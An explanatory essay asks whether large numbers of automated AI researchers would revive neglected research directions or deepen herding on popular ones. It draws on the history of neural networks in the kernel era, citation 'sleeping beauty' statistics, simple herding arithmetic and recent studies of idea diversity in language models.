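# Would automated AI researchers rescue neglected ideas or amplify research fashion?

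## Why neural networks were unpopular, and what an automated AI researcher is

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop AI. The systems think up ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and interpret the results. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already hand a growing part of this work to their own models, and many forecasts of fast AI progress assume that models will eventually do all of it. Those forecasts are mostly about how much research labour there will be, but it also matters which ideas that labour goes to. Human researchers concentrate on some lines of work and leave others almost untouched, and a large AI workforce could take up the neglected ones or add to the work on popular ones.

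Neural networks, the foundation of nearly all current AI, are a famous example of a *neglected idea*, meaning a research direction that gets little work although nobody has ruled out its promise. They were out of favour with most academic researchers from the mid-1990s to about 2010. It is harder to say whether this was also due to *research fashion*, the concentration of work on popular directions beyond what their merits justify, because the method that displaced neural networks had considerable strengths.

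### Two ways of learning from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by adjustable weights w₁, w₂, …, adds the results and an adjustable constant b, and passes the sum through a simple curve g. Its output is g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs of the next. A network that classifies handwritten digits takes the brightness of every pixel as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit.

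Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures how wrong the output is, and every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error. Knowing which way to move a weight in the middle layers is difficult. Backpropagation, the standard solution, starts at the last layer and uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate each layer's corrections from those of the layer after it.

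This procedure does not guarantee a good result. The error forms a landscape over all possible weights, with many valleys, so two runs from different random starts can end in different ones. Someone also has to choose the number of layers, the number of units and the size of each correction, and a poor choice can ruin the result. In *AI's Road to the Mainstream*, the machine-learning researcher Braun (2016) recalls the common understanding that in deep networks, those with many layers, the error signal shrank from layer to layer on its way back, so the early layers learned very little.

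A support vector machine goes at the same task differently. Suppose that the examples are of two kinds, ones and sevens, and picture each as a point in space. Many boundaries would separate the two groups. The support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin, that is, the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side. Where no straight boundary will do, it relies on a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two examples are and that the user fixes in advance. The machine then classifies a new example x by the sign of

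Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b,

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and αᵢ is the weight that training gives it. Most of the αᵢ come out as zero. The examples that keep a weight are the ones at or near the boundary, and these are the "support vectors". *Kernel methods* is the family name for techniques that compare examples through a fixed similarity function in this way.

The method had clear attractions for a researcher in 1995. Finding the αᵢ is a convex problem, so every run arrives at the same best solution. Statistical learning theory supplied bounds on how often the machine would err on new examples, and those bounds could depend on the width of the margin instead of the number of input dimensions. The method did well on datasets of a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which is what most people had. It also needed little tuning, often just of the kernel's width and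 a penalty for points on the wrong side. Its weakness was that a fixed similarity function, unlike a neural network, cannot learn which features of an image matter. Few people noticed this weakness on small datasets with features that an expert had designed by hand.

### The kernel era

The kernel era, when academic machine learning preferred these methods to neural networks, ran from roughly 1995 to 2010. Its main dates, with those on either side, are these:

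- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. Others had found the basic idea before them.
- 1992 to 1995: Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs developed the support vector machine, first for cleanly separable data and then in a form that tolerates some misclassified points.
- 1996: The manufacturer NCR built a neural digit reader, also from Bell Labs, into its commercial cheque-reading machines, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*.
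- 1997: Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a network design that can carry information across long sequences.
- 2004: The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began to fund a small group around Hinton, who was by then in Toronto.
- 2006: Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train "deep belief networks" one layer at a time, which got around some of the trouble with depth.
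- 2012: Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, working with him, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a deep neural network.

The ImageNet contest shows the neglect most clearly. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the making of the ImageNet dataset, turned it into a competition in 2010. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, eleven teams entered the first year and fewer the second. Support vector machines won both times, with hardly any improvement in the second year. Nobody submitted a deep neural network until the third year, when Hinton's team entered one that put the right label among its top five guesses 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. Li's first reaction was disbelief. She later wrote that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased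 in glass".

Teaching and money followed the same pattern. According to Understanding AI, a Princeton graduate student left the neural network lecture of an AI course in autumn 2008 with the impression that the subject was a backwater. In 2009 Hinton told machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's graphics cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, and Nvidia refused. Within months of AlexNet, Google paid $44 million for the company he had formed with his two students.

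These are anecdotes, not counts of papers, grants or posts. Neural networks were still used while they were out of favour, and at one point the Bell Labs system read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. The field also turned away from them gradually. Communications of the ACM points out that students in the mid-1990s could still meet them as something new and exciting. Even while the idea was neglected, several very good researchers and their groups never stopped developing it: Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Schmidhuber in Lugano.

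Braun, who worked in machine learning until 2015, thinks the field was prone to fashion. It has only a few basic problems, such as sorting things into classes or predicting a number, and many approaches to each, so progress often consisted of replacing one approach with another to the same problem. The community moved from neural networks to support vector machines and then to boosting and random forests, which combine many simple predictors. He remembers one statistical technique that was "hot" for two years, but he could no longer say why it mattered. Yet the argument for support vector machines rested on a mathematical fact, that training one has a single best solution. Researchers may have had sound reasons to prefer kernel methods such as support vector machines for the problems they were working on, and then come to treat that preference as a judgement about what was worth trying at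 all.

### What AI research agents do now

An *AI research agent* is a present-day system, built on a language model, that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up results. An *automated AI researcher*, which does not exist yet, would do the whole job of a human AI researcher, including choosing what to work on. Much of the argument about AI and neglected ideas depends on this difference, so it matters how close the companies are to building an automated AI researcher.

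OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached the "automated research intern", its halfway mark towards an automated AI researcher. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for the automated AI researcher is March 2028. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. These figures measure running time, not useful output, and a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

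Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems right because people supervised the work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

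The fullest outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. After eleven weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. This last point matters for neglected ideas because a laboratory could become twice as fast at improving the kind of model it already has without becoming any better at noticing a different kind.

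People at OpenAI set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company classified its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent work grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found a similar pattern outside the laboratories. People typically make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

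So today's agents work mainly on problems that people choose for them, and the companies have them improve the large language models that the whole industry is building. This adds a great deal of labour to the most popular direction in the field. It is not evidence that the agents themselves prefer conventional research, since nobody has let them choose.

There are signs that this is changing. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a small part of *research taste*, the ability to pick, before anyone has run the experiments, the questions and methods that will lead to good results. It is also very different from picking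 a direction that most of the field has given up on. Agents have also become good at reproducing other people's work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That skill could help anyone who wants to retest an old idea, provided that the code has survived.

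### Rescue and amplification

This history suggests two hypotheses about automated research. The *rescue* hypothesis is that ideas stay neglected mainly because too few researchers are willing to pursue them. A human researcher who spends five years on an unpopular method risks a career, so few do it. Copies of an AI system have no careers to lose, and there can be a great many of them. With enough copies at work, some copy would try each neglected idea, and the next idea like neural networks would not stay neglected for fifteen years.

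The *amplification* hypothesis is that automated researchers would raise the *consensus share*, the fraction of researchers, human or AI, who work on the favoured direction. Language models get their preferences from the existing literature, most of which covers popular methods. Human researchers read the same literature, but they differ in training, temperament and stubbornness, whereas thousands of AI agents may be copies of one model. If that model favours the popular choice, all of its copies will too. This is a form of *herding*, which includes choosing a direction because others have chosen it or because one source has influenced everybody.

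Automation could both amplify research fashion and rescue neglected ideas. Suppose that a field makes 1,000 research attempts a year and that 2% of them, or 20, go to some neglected idea. Automation raises the total to 10,000, but the AI researchers are more conventional than the people and give the idea only 0.5%, or 50 attempts. The idea's share has fallen, as the amplification hypothesis predicts, but it gets more attempts than before because the total has grown. That growth depends on labour being the scarce resource. If each attempt needs a large training run, the limit is *experiment compute*, the computing power available for testing research ideas, and extra labour may raise the total only to 1,500. At 0.5%, the idea then gets seven or eight attempts, fewer than the 20 it got before automation.

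An attempt also has to get through several stages before it changes anything, so counting attempts is not enough. Somebody has to propose the idea, carry it out competently, judge the result worth pursuing and pass it on to others. If a thousand present-day agents had worked on image recognition in 2000, one of them would quite likely have proposed a deeper neural network, and writing the code would have been easy. But with the small datasets and slow chips of the time, the network might well have lost to a support vector machine. An agent that ranked ideas by their scores would then have dropped it, and any others that could see the ranking would have had one more reason to work on kernel methods. The agents would have proposed and tested a neglected idea, but the way they judged and shared results would have kept it neglected.

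The story depends on the assumption that too few attempts held neural networks back. The main constraint may instead have been a lack of data and computing power, in which case a thousand agents in 2000 could have done little to rescue them.

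## Would more researchers have brought neural networks forward?

According to the rescue hypothesis, neural networks were held back in the kernel era because too few people worked on them. On this view, if a few hundred more researchers had stayed with neural networks after 1995, they would have found what was missing and built something like AlexNet well before 2012. Many people who lived through the period disagree. They think success depended on faster computers or larger collections of labelled examples, and that extra researchers would not have made it come sooner.

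### The case that too few people were looking

Backpropagation had a slow start even before the kernel era, and slow computers do not explain all of it. In his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton credits Paul Werbos with what was probably the first proper version, in a 1974 thesis. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams, who did not know about Werbos, reinvented the method in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well, and David Parker and LeCun each came up with it that same year. Since so many people reached the idea independently, it cannot have been very hard to think of. But for eleven years nobody took up Werbos's thesis or tried a second problem after the first had gone badly.

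During the kernel era, researchers also had career reasons to avoid neural networks. Bengio recalls in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* that he had to push his students to work on them. The students feared that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject, which happened quite often. In Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher and a sceptic, repeats an inside joke of the time that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the field's main conference. Career worries like these would not hold back an AI system.

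Some researchers knew that neural networks were ahead on a task and still looked elsewhere. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints part of a conversation between the podcast host Lukas Biewald and Peter Norvig, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Biewald remembers the machine-learning researcher Daphne Koller telling him in about 2003 that the best handwriting-recognition systems were neural networks, but they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Norvig also had doubts about the networks that read digits, because their builders seemed to him to be tuning them to individual examples. Looking back, he thinks their success should have been a hint.

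Several of the fixes that later made deep networks trainable also took few resources to test. In backpropagation, the correction for an early layer contains one factor for each layer above it, whose size depends on the weights and on the slope of the curve g. A common choice for g was the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and never steeper than 1/4. With weights of about 1, five such layers can shrink the correction to (1/4)⁵, or roughly a thousandth, of its original size. A *rectified unit* uses g(z) = max(0, z) instead. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so active units don't cause this shrinkage.

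The random starting weights cause a similar problem. A unit that adds up k inputs, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size s, passes on a signal about s√k times as strong as the one it received. With 100 inputs, the signal falls to a tenth of its strength at every layer if s = 0.01, but keeps its strength if s = 0.1. In his lecture, Hinton blamed initial weights that were typically too small. Both changes take a line or two of code, and a graduate student could have tried them on the small networks of 1995, but they became standard only around 2010. Hinton's group had by then used a less direct method, the layer-by-layer training of 2006, which mattered much less once people used rectified units.

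This is a good argument for more researchers, but the people who worked on neural networks all along, some of them brilliant, misjudged what was wrong for years. Malik writes that they put a lot of their effort into unsupervised methods, which learn from unlabelled examples, and that these did little for the benchmark problems the field cared about. According to the abstract of a talk by Hinton, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, deep networks had fallen out of favour because labelled data was scarce and the weights were hard to optimise, and training on unlabelled data first would solve both problems. In a 2019 interview transcribed by VoiceTube, Hinton says that he and his colleagues had long suspected that the problem lay in their algorithms and their objective functions, the formulas that measure error, but "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale."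 Doubling the number of people who shared the mistaken diagnosis might mostly have doubled the work on unsupervised learning.

### The case that computers were too slow

Patrick Winston, a professor of AI at MIT, told Wenz (2017) in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that there were no impressive results "until computers grew up", and that computing power remained the most important enabler of deep learning. Norvig agrees. In *Singularity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2020), he told Biewald that Hinton gave a talk on neural networks at Berkeley in about 1981, when Norvig was a graduate student there. The students liked the idea so much that they built a network from scratch. It learned a toy problem and then a slightly harder one. On the first real problem, it ran overnight without settling on an answer. They gave it another day, then went back to their usual methods. Norvig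 guesses that run would have taken five seconds on the computers of 2020.

The story shows how slow computers can lead people to abandon an idea without deciding that it is wrong. It is also an example of giving up after two days, much as Hinton did with backpropagation in the same year. Nobody knows whether the Berkeley network would have converged on a faster machine, since it may have had a bug.

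Comparing AlexNet with its ancestors gives stronger evidence. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's design differed little from the image-recognition networks LeCun had built in the 1990s, but it was far larger. A document reader that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable parameters, and AlexNet had 60 million. Its creators trained it on two graphics cards, hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. At one two-hundredth of the speed, a one-week training run would take almost four years, even on a 2012 processor. More researchers could not have made such a run practical in 1998.

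In the lecture, Hinton says the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow and the labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. A later list of his, which appears in University of Waterloo lecture slides, gives the figures as millions and thousands. His two estimates of computing speed differ by a factor of a thousand, so they are clearly impressions. But even the smaller shortfall is a serious obstacle. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings. That is fifteen years, about the length of the kernel era, if computers double in speed every eighteen months, and twenty years if they double every two years.

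More researchers could have closed a little of this gap. Careful programming can make the same chip train a network several times faster, and a popular method attracts money for bigger machines. Researchers in 1998 would also have gained from ready-made software, which Norvig and his friends lacked. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) lists software tools alongside hardware as a great influence on the field's progress. Still, it would have been hard to reach a factor of a thousand this way.

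### The case that there was too little data

Training a network with 60 million parameters takes a great many examples, and for most of the kernel era nobody had that many. Caltech 101, a dataset Fei-Fei Li built as a doctoral student, had 9,000 images. Malik says that this and other earlier datasets were too small to train such a network, and that his colleagues in computer vision regarded the larger collections of digits and tiny pictures as toys. ImageNet had 14 million images. Li's team first planned to hire Princeton students to choose and label them, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut that to two years. The photographs were available because people had begun uploading their own to sites such as Flickr.

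However, data was scarce partly because researchers gave it little attention. Li says that people "did not believe in data" before ImageNet. One mentor told her she had taken the idea way too far, and when she presented the dataset in 2009, the conference put it in a poster session. The doubts were reasonable given the methods then in favour, since the support vector machines that won the first two contests seemed to gain little from the extra images.

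This made neural networks unusually hard to rescue. Researchers who used kernel methods saw no point in large datasets, and deep networks looked hopeless to anyone with a small one. A commenter on the Understanding AI article concluded that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the components worked only in combination. That goes a bit too far, since neural networks were already reading cheques, but it describes image recognition well. A researcher who changed only one thing at a time would have kept finding that the change didn't help.

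### How much of the delay was neglect

At a rough estimate, a few more interested researchers might well have brought neural networks forward by two years, at least in image recognition. When the first ImageNet contest opened in 2010, the dataset was ready and Nvidia had been offering CUDA, its software for running general programs on graphics chips, for more than three years. Yet nobody entered a deep network in the first two contests, which looks like neglect. A bolder guess is four years, because CUDA and Mechanical Turk both existed in 2006. A determined team could have spent two years on labelling, as Li's did, and been ready to train a large network in 2008 instead of 2012, the year of AlexNet.

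Extra researchers might have brought the breakthrough forward by two to four years, out of a delay of about fifteen. That is far too little to make neural networks a model case for the rescue hypothesis. The estimate could be too low, because better starting weights and rectified units might have produced good results on smaller problems in the late 1990s, and those results might have persuaded somebody to pay for data and machines sooner. It could also be too high, because the team of 2006 would have had to know that neural networks needed scale, and hardly anybody did.

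A large AI workforce would help with some of these obstacles and not with others:

| What held neural networks back | Would abundant AI labour remove it? |
|---|---|
| Few people were willing to work on them | Yes, provided that some of the AI researchers pick the idea or receive it as an assignment |
| Nobody had tried certain cheap fixes, such as larger starting weights and rectified units | Mostly, since each needs only small experiments |
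| Researchers had to write their own software | Yes |
| Computers were too slow | No, although better code would stretch the available computing power |
| There were too few labelled examples | Partly: AI can gather and label material that exists in digital form, but cannot supply photographs that nobody has taken |

The last row has a problem, because an AI workforce able to label millions of photographs in 2000 would already have contained the image recogniser that the labelled photographs were meant to train. This may not matter for a future neglected idea, since present models can label a great deal, unless the idea concerns something they do badly.

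### Judging a neglected idea by its success

Neural networks are the standard example of a neglected idea because they eventually succeeded. In 1995 nobody knew they would, and even the experts guessed badly. Hinton's lecture ends with a pair of bets made that year by two people who knew the rival methods as well as anyone. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet against him, and also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Jackel lost the first bet and Vapnik lost the second. They were arguing about theory, but in Hinton's view neural networks were actually limited by computers and data.

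A list of neglected ideas in 1995 would have included many besides neural networks, each with a few stubborn supporters who had reasons to think it would eventually succeed. Most of those ideas are still neglected, and few people write histories of them. To judge whether unpopular ideas are worth working on, we need to know how many there were as well as how the best one turned out.

The closest thing to a base rate comes from the study of citations, where a "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then becomes heavily cited. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century. Earlier searches had used arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep and how loudly it must wake. Ke and colleagues replaced these with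 a single number, the beauty coefficient B. Take the year tₘ in which a paper received its most citations, and draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication up to that peak. If ℓₜ is the height of the line in year t and cₜ is the number of citations that the paper actually received, then

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = tₘ.

Suppose a paper gets no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20. The line rises by 2 a year, the gaps in years one to nine add up to 90, and B is 90. If the paper had received 5 citations in each of those nine years, B would be only 9. A paper whose citations grow in a straight line has a B of zero.

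The vast majority of papers had low values of B. The rest spread over several orders of magnitude, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Extreme cases were too common to be due to chance. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping them in time order, the highest value of B was 30, compared with 1,722 for a real physics paper from 1951. One of the highest scorers in any field, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, received little attention for more than a century.

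The share of papers that count as sleeping beauties depends on the cutoff, and there is no natural one. Aghayeva, in *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, reports that Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004, found them at a rate of about 0.01% of papers a year, using his own thresholds. She estimates that the 2015 study raises this rate at least a hundredfold, which would make it 1% or more. If, for illustration, 1% of all papers are sleeping beauties and half of all papers attract little notice at first, then 2% of the little-noticed papers eventually gain recognition.

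A neglected paper's chance of being recognized also falls with time. Van Raan's *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* cites his earlier finding that the chance of waking from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that he guesses a paper with no citations after ten years will never have any.

These figures don't fit the question about neural networks well. Citations show which papers people came to use, so a good idea that nobody revived looks the same as a bad one. The base rate therefore understates how many neglected ideas have promise. Ke and colleagues also left out papers with no citations, which would include some of the most neglected ideas. And they counted papers, whereas a neglected idea is a whole direction of research. Neural networks might hardly register on their scale, because the main papers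 probably kept collecting citations throughout the kernel era. Hinton notes that psychologists went on using backpropagation to model the mind and that it was in wide practical use, for instance against credit-card fraud.

A high value of B also doesn't indicate why a paper slept. Aghayeva lists several reasons, including an obscure place of publication, a lack of theory to explain the result, and a lack of tools to test it. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) mentions important physics papers that lay dormant for decades until experimental technique improved. An author's fame doesn't always prevent neglect, since a well-known 1935 paper by Einstein and two colleagues is among the top sleeping beauties in physics. More readers might have brought the obscure papers to attention sooner, but they could have done much less for papers that needed an instrument nobody had built.

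### Numbers against herding

If most neglected ideas are useless and nobody can tell which ones are not, the obvious strategy is to try many of them. Whether a larger workforce would do so depends on how much of it follows the consensus. Let n be the number of researchers, human or AI, let c be the consensus share, and let m be the number of alternatives to the favoured direction. Then n(1 − c) researchers work on something else. If they spread out evenly, each alternative gets

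n(1 − c) / m

researchers. The numbers below are illustrative, with m fixed at 50:

| Researchers (n) | Consensus share (c) | Researchers outside the consensus | Researchers per alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 500 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | 0.02 |

A tenth of a researcher per alternative means that five ideas have one person each and the other 45 have nobody. If the workforce grows 100-fold and its habits stay the same, every alternative has a team of ten. Even if the share working on the consensus rises to 99.5%, each alternative still gets ten times as much attention as before. The gain disappears at 99.95%, and at 99.99% the alternatives get less attention than they did with 100 researchers.

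So adding researchers can make up for moderate herding but not near-total herding. A consensus share of 99.99% would be very strange among people, because it would mean that only one in 10,000 researchers, with their different teachers and rivalries, had chosen another approach. It would be less strange among copies of a single AI model. If the copies choose separately from the same starting point, 1 − c is the probability that the model picks something other than its most likely choice, and there is no obvious reason why that could not be one in 10,000. A change in training that altered this probability would alter the choices of the whole workforce. Experiments can measure how strongly AI agents converge in practice.

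The formula also assumes that the neglected idea is among the m alternatives. If the model never generates the idea, no researchers will work on it, however large n is. And if there are 5,000 alternatives worth trying instead of 50, then with 10,000 researchers and a 95% consensus share, each alternative is back to a tenth of a researcher.

It is also doubtful that the dissenters would spread out evenly, because copies of one model are likely to share their second choices as well as their first. If 450 of the 500 dissenters chose the same five alternatives, the other 45 would have about one researcher each instead of ten. And if an idea works only in combination with another neglected one, as deep networks did with large datasets, there are far more alternatives to cover. Fifty ideas make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, so 500 dissenters working on one pair each could not cover even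 half of the pairs.

Someone also has to persist with the idea. The formula treats ten researchers as ten chances, but ten copies that run the same quick test and stop at the same disappointing result are closer to one chance. Three very able people worked on backpropagation in 1981, and it still needed one of them to return to it four years later. An AI researcher could certainly do that, if it or its employer kept a record of failed attempts and had a reason to reopen them.

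The assumption that fits neural networks worst is that there is enough compute to test the idea properly. Suppose a field has enough compute for 100 serious experiments a year and divides them in the same proportions as its researchers. If 95% of researchers work on the consensus approach and the rest are spread evenly across 50 alternatives, each alternative gets one experiment every ten years, whether the field has 100 researchers or 10,000.

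## How language models come up with research ideas

Researchers can't easily measure how often a model would propose something other than its most likely choice when the options are whole research programmes, such as kernel methods and neural networks. They have mostly measured how similar AI-generated ideas are to one another, how far they move from the papers that prompted them, and how they compare with what people publish.

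Ideas can be similar to each other, close to their sources, or popular, and these properties are easy to confuse. If a thousand agents had all proposed deep neural networks for image recognition in 2000, their ideas would have been similar but not popular. An agent that reads five obscure papers and changes one detail stays close to its sources without following fashion. A set of proposals spread evenly over the ten busiest topics in a field would look diverse but include no neglected ideas. The amplification hypothesis is about popularity, but most experiments measure one of the other two properties because a program can easily compute how similar two texts are.

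### What the training text contains

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The best predictions match the frequencies in the text. If 95% of papers on some problem use kernel methods, a well-trained model gives kernel methods a probability of about 95%. So this stage alone would reproduce the popular method's share of the literature without raising it, and a method used in 5% of the papers would still come up about one time in twenty.

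The references that models supply suggest how strongly they favour well-known work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models in four fields. The real ones had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because human reference lists favour well-cited papers too, and a paper with 1,000 citations appears in 1,000 lists. The check also left out invented references, and a model is probably more likely to get the details right for a famous paper. Still, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models also strongly favoured highly cited and recent work. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) similarly reports that models asked for novel research ideas recombine the parts of the literature where papers are already dense.

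### How later training narrows the choice

After this first stage, developers train the model to be useful. It usually learns from example answers first (supervised fine-tuning), then from people's rankings of answers (preference training), and often from tasks that a program can check. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias, so preference training makes likely answers even more likely.

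A simple model of this effect raises each probability pᵢ to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

qᵢ = pᵢ^γ / Σⱼ pⱼ^γ.

Suppose the favoured direction starts with 95% and 50 alternatives have 0.1% each. With γ = 2, the favoured direction ends up with 99.994%. If 10,000 copies chose separately, an average of about 0.5 copies would choose any of the alternatives, compared with five people in a human field of 100. Sharpening shrinks the minority's share most when the minority is scattered across many directions. A single rival that started with the whole 5% would keep about 0.3%, or roughly 28 of the 10,000 copies. The value γ = 2 is only illustrative, but it shows how a moderate change in training could produce near-total herding.

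Researchers disagree about which stage of training most reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises experiments in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, then reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA, all of a model's answers had the same meaning. TruthfulQA consists largely of factual questions, for which one answer is often enough, so this result is less worrying than it would be for open-ended questions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) used open-ended questions to compare successive stages of training, and found very similar outputs after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training had begun. If that is right, typicality bias among raters cannot be the whole explanation.

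Both stages may contribute. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites experiments in which models asked to draw at random from a distribution collapsed to one answer, and the collapse got worse at every stage of later training. The same models could describe the distribution correctly. This mildly supports the rescue hypothesis, since a model that rarely proposes an unpopular method may still be able to list it. However, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, cannot recover the diversity that training has removed.

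Training a model specifically for science may further narrow the range of its ideas. In *Sparks of Science* (2025), training models on structured hypotheses from real papers made them write hypotheses more like experts do. One model's score for how distinct its ideas were fell from 0.7146 to 0.6288.

### What the search tool returns

Most AI research agents search the literature before proposing ideas, so the search tool also influences them. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated a scientific community in which language models wrote papers and chose references from a list of search results. The search engine returned the most cited matches, and citations became concentrated on a few papers. Showing random papers instead reduced this concentration more than hiding the citation information did. The search tool therefore contributed more to the concentration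 than the models' tendency to choose well-cited work, and it is much easier to change than a model.

Reading more widely may not be enough to make agents' proposals more diverse. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published no later than 2025, then compared them with papers that people published in 2026. When the agents were assigned a direction, the citations of those based on four of the models were up to three times as diverse as the human researchers'. But no group of agents matched the researchers' *idea diversity*, meaning how widely a set of ideas spreads over distinct directions, although the best group came within half a percentage point in one field.

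### Asking the same model again

The best-known early result on repetition comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic and turned each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then compared the embeddings using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts are alike, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after duplicates were removed, and each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the one before. The count depends on the threshold, and nobody had asked people for 4,000 ideas on one topic, so 200 might not be a poor result. But it does show that asking for many more ideas can add few new ones.

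Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, propose two causes of repetition in models' ideas. One is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones in the same session. The other is the lack of a division of knowledge. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer draw on different knowledge, while separate sessions with a model all draw on the same knowledge.

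In one experiment, 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each proposed ten fitness products. Each idea was assigned one category for context, one for psychological need and one for product form, which gives 810 possible combinations. The people covered 208 of these and GPT-4o covered 89. Within a single session, GPT-4o's ideas were as varied as one person's, and both added about one new category per idea. The gap was already there in the first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6-sol. Ten ideas of the same kind would have covered 3, so almost all the GPT-5.6-sol sessions must have started with much the same sort of product.

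The explanation fits the history of neural networks well, although Deng and colleagues' evidence comes from fitness products rather than research programmes, and they could restore the variety by giving each session a different persona. Neural networks survived the kernel era because a few groups started from their own knowledge and convictions, which differed from those of the rest of the field. If every laboratory had started from the same summary of the literature, probably none would have kept working on them.

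Some of this variety may return when a model serves many different people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. They got 22 distinct ideas. Two ideas were each suggested to two researchers, and both were about uncertainty in clinical image analysis, a highly cited theme. Two repeats are too few to show a general pattern, but they are what we would expect if models fall back on popular topics when they know little about the person asking.

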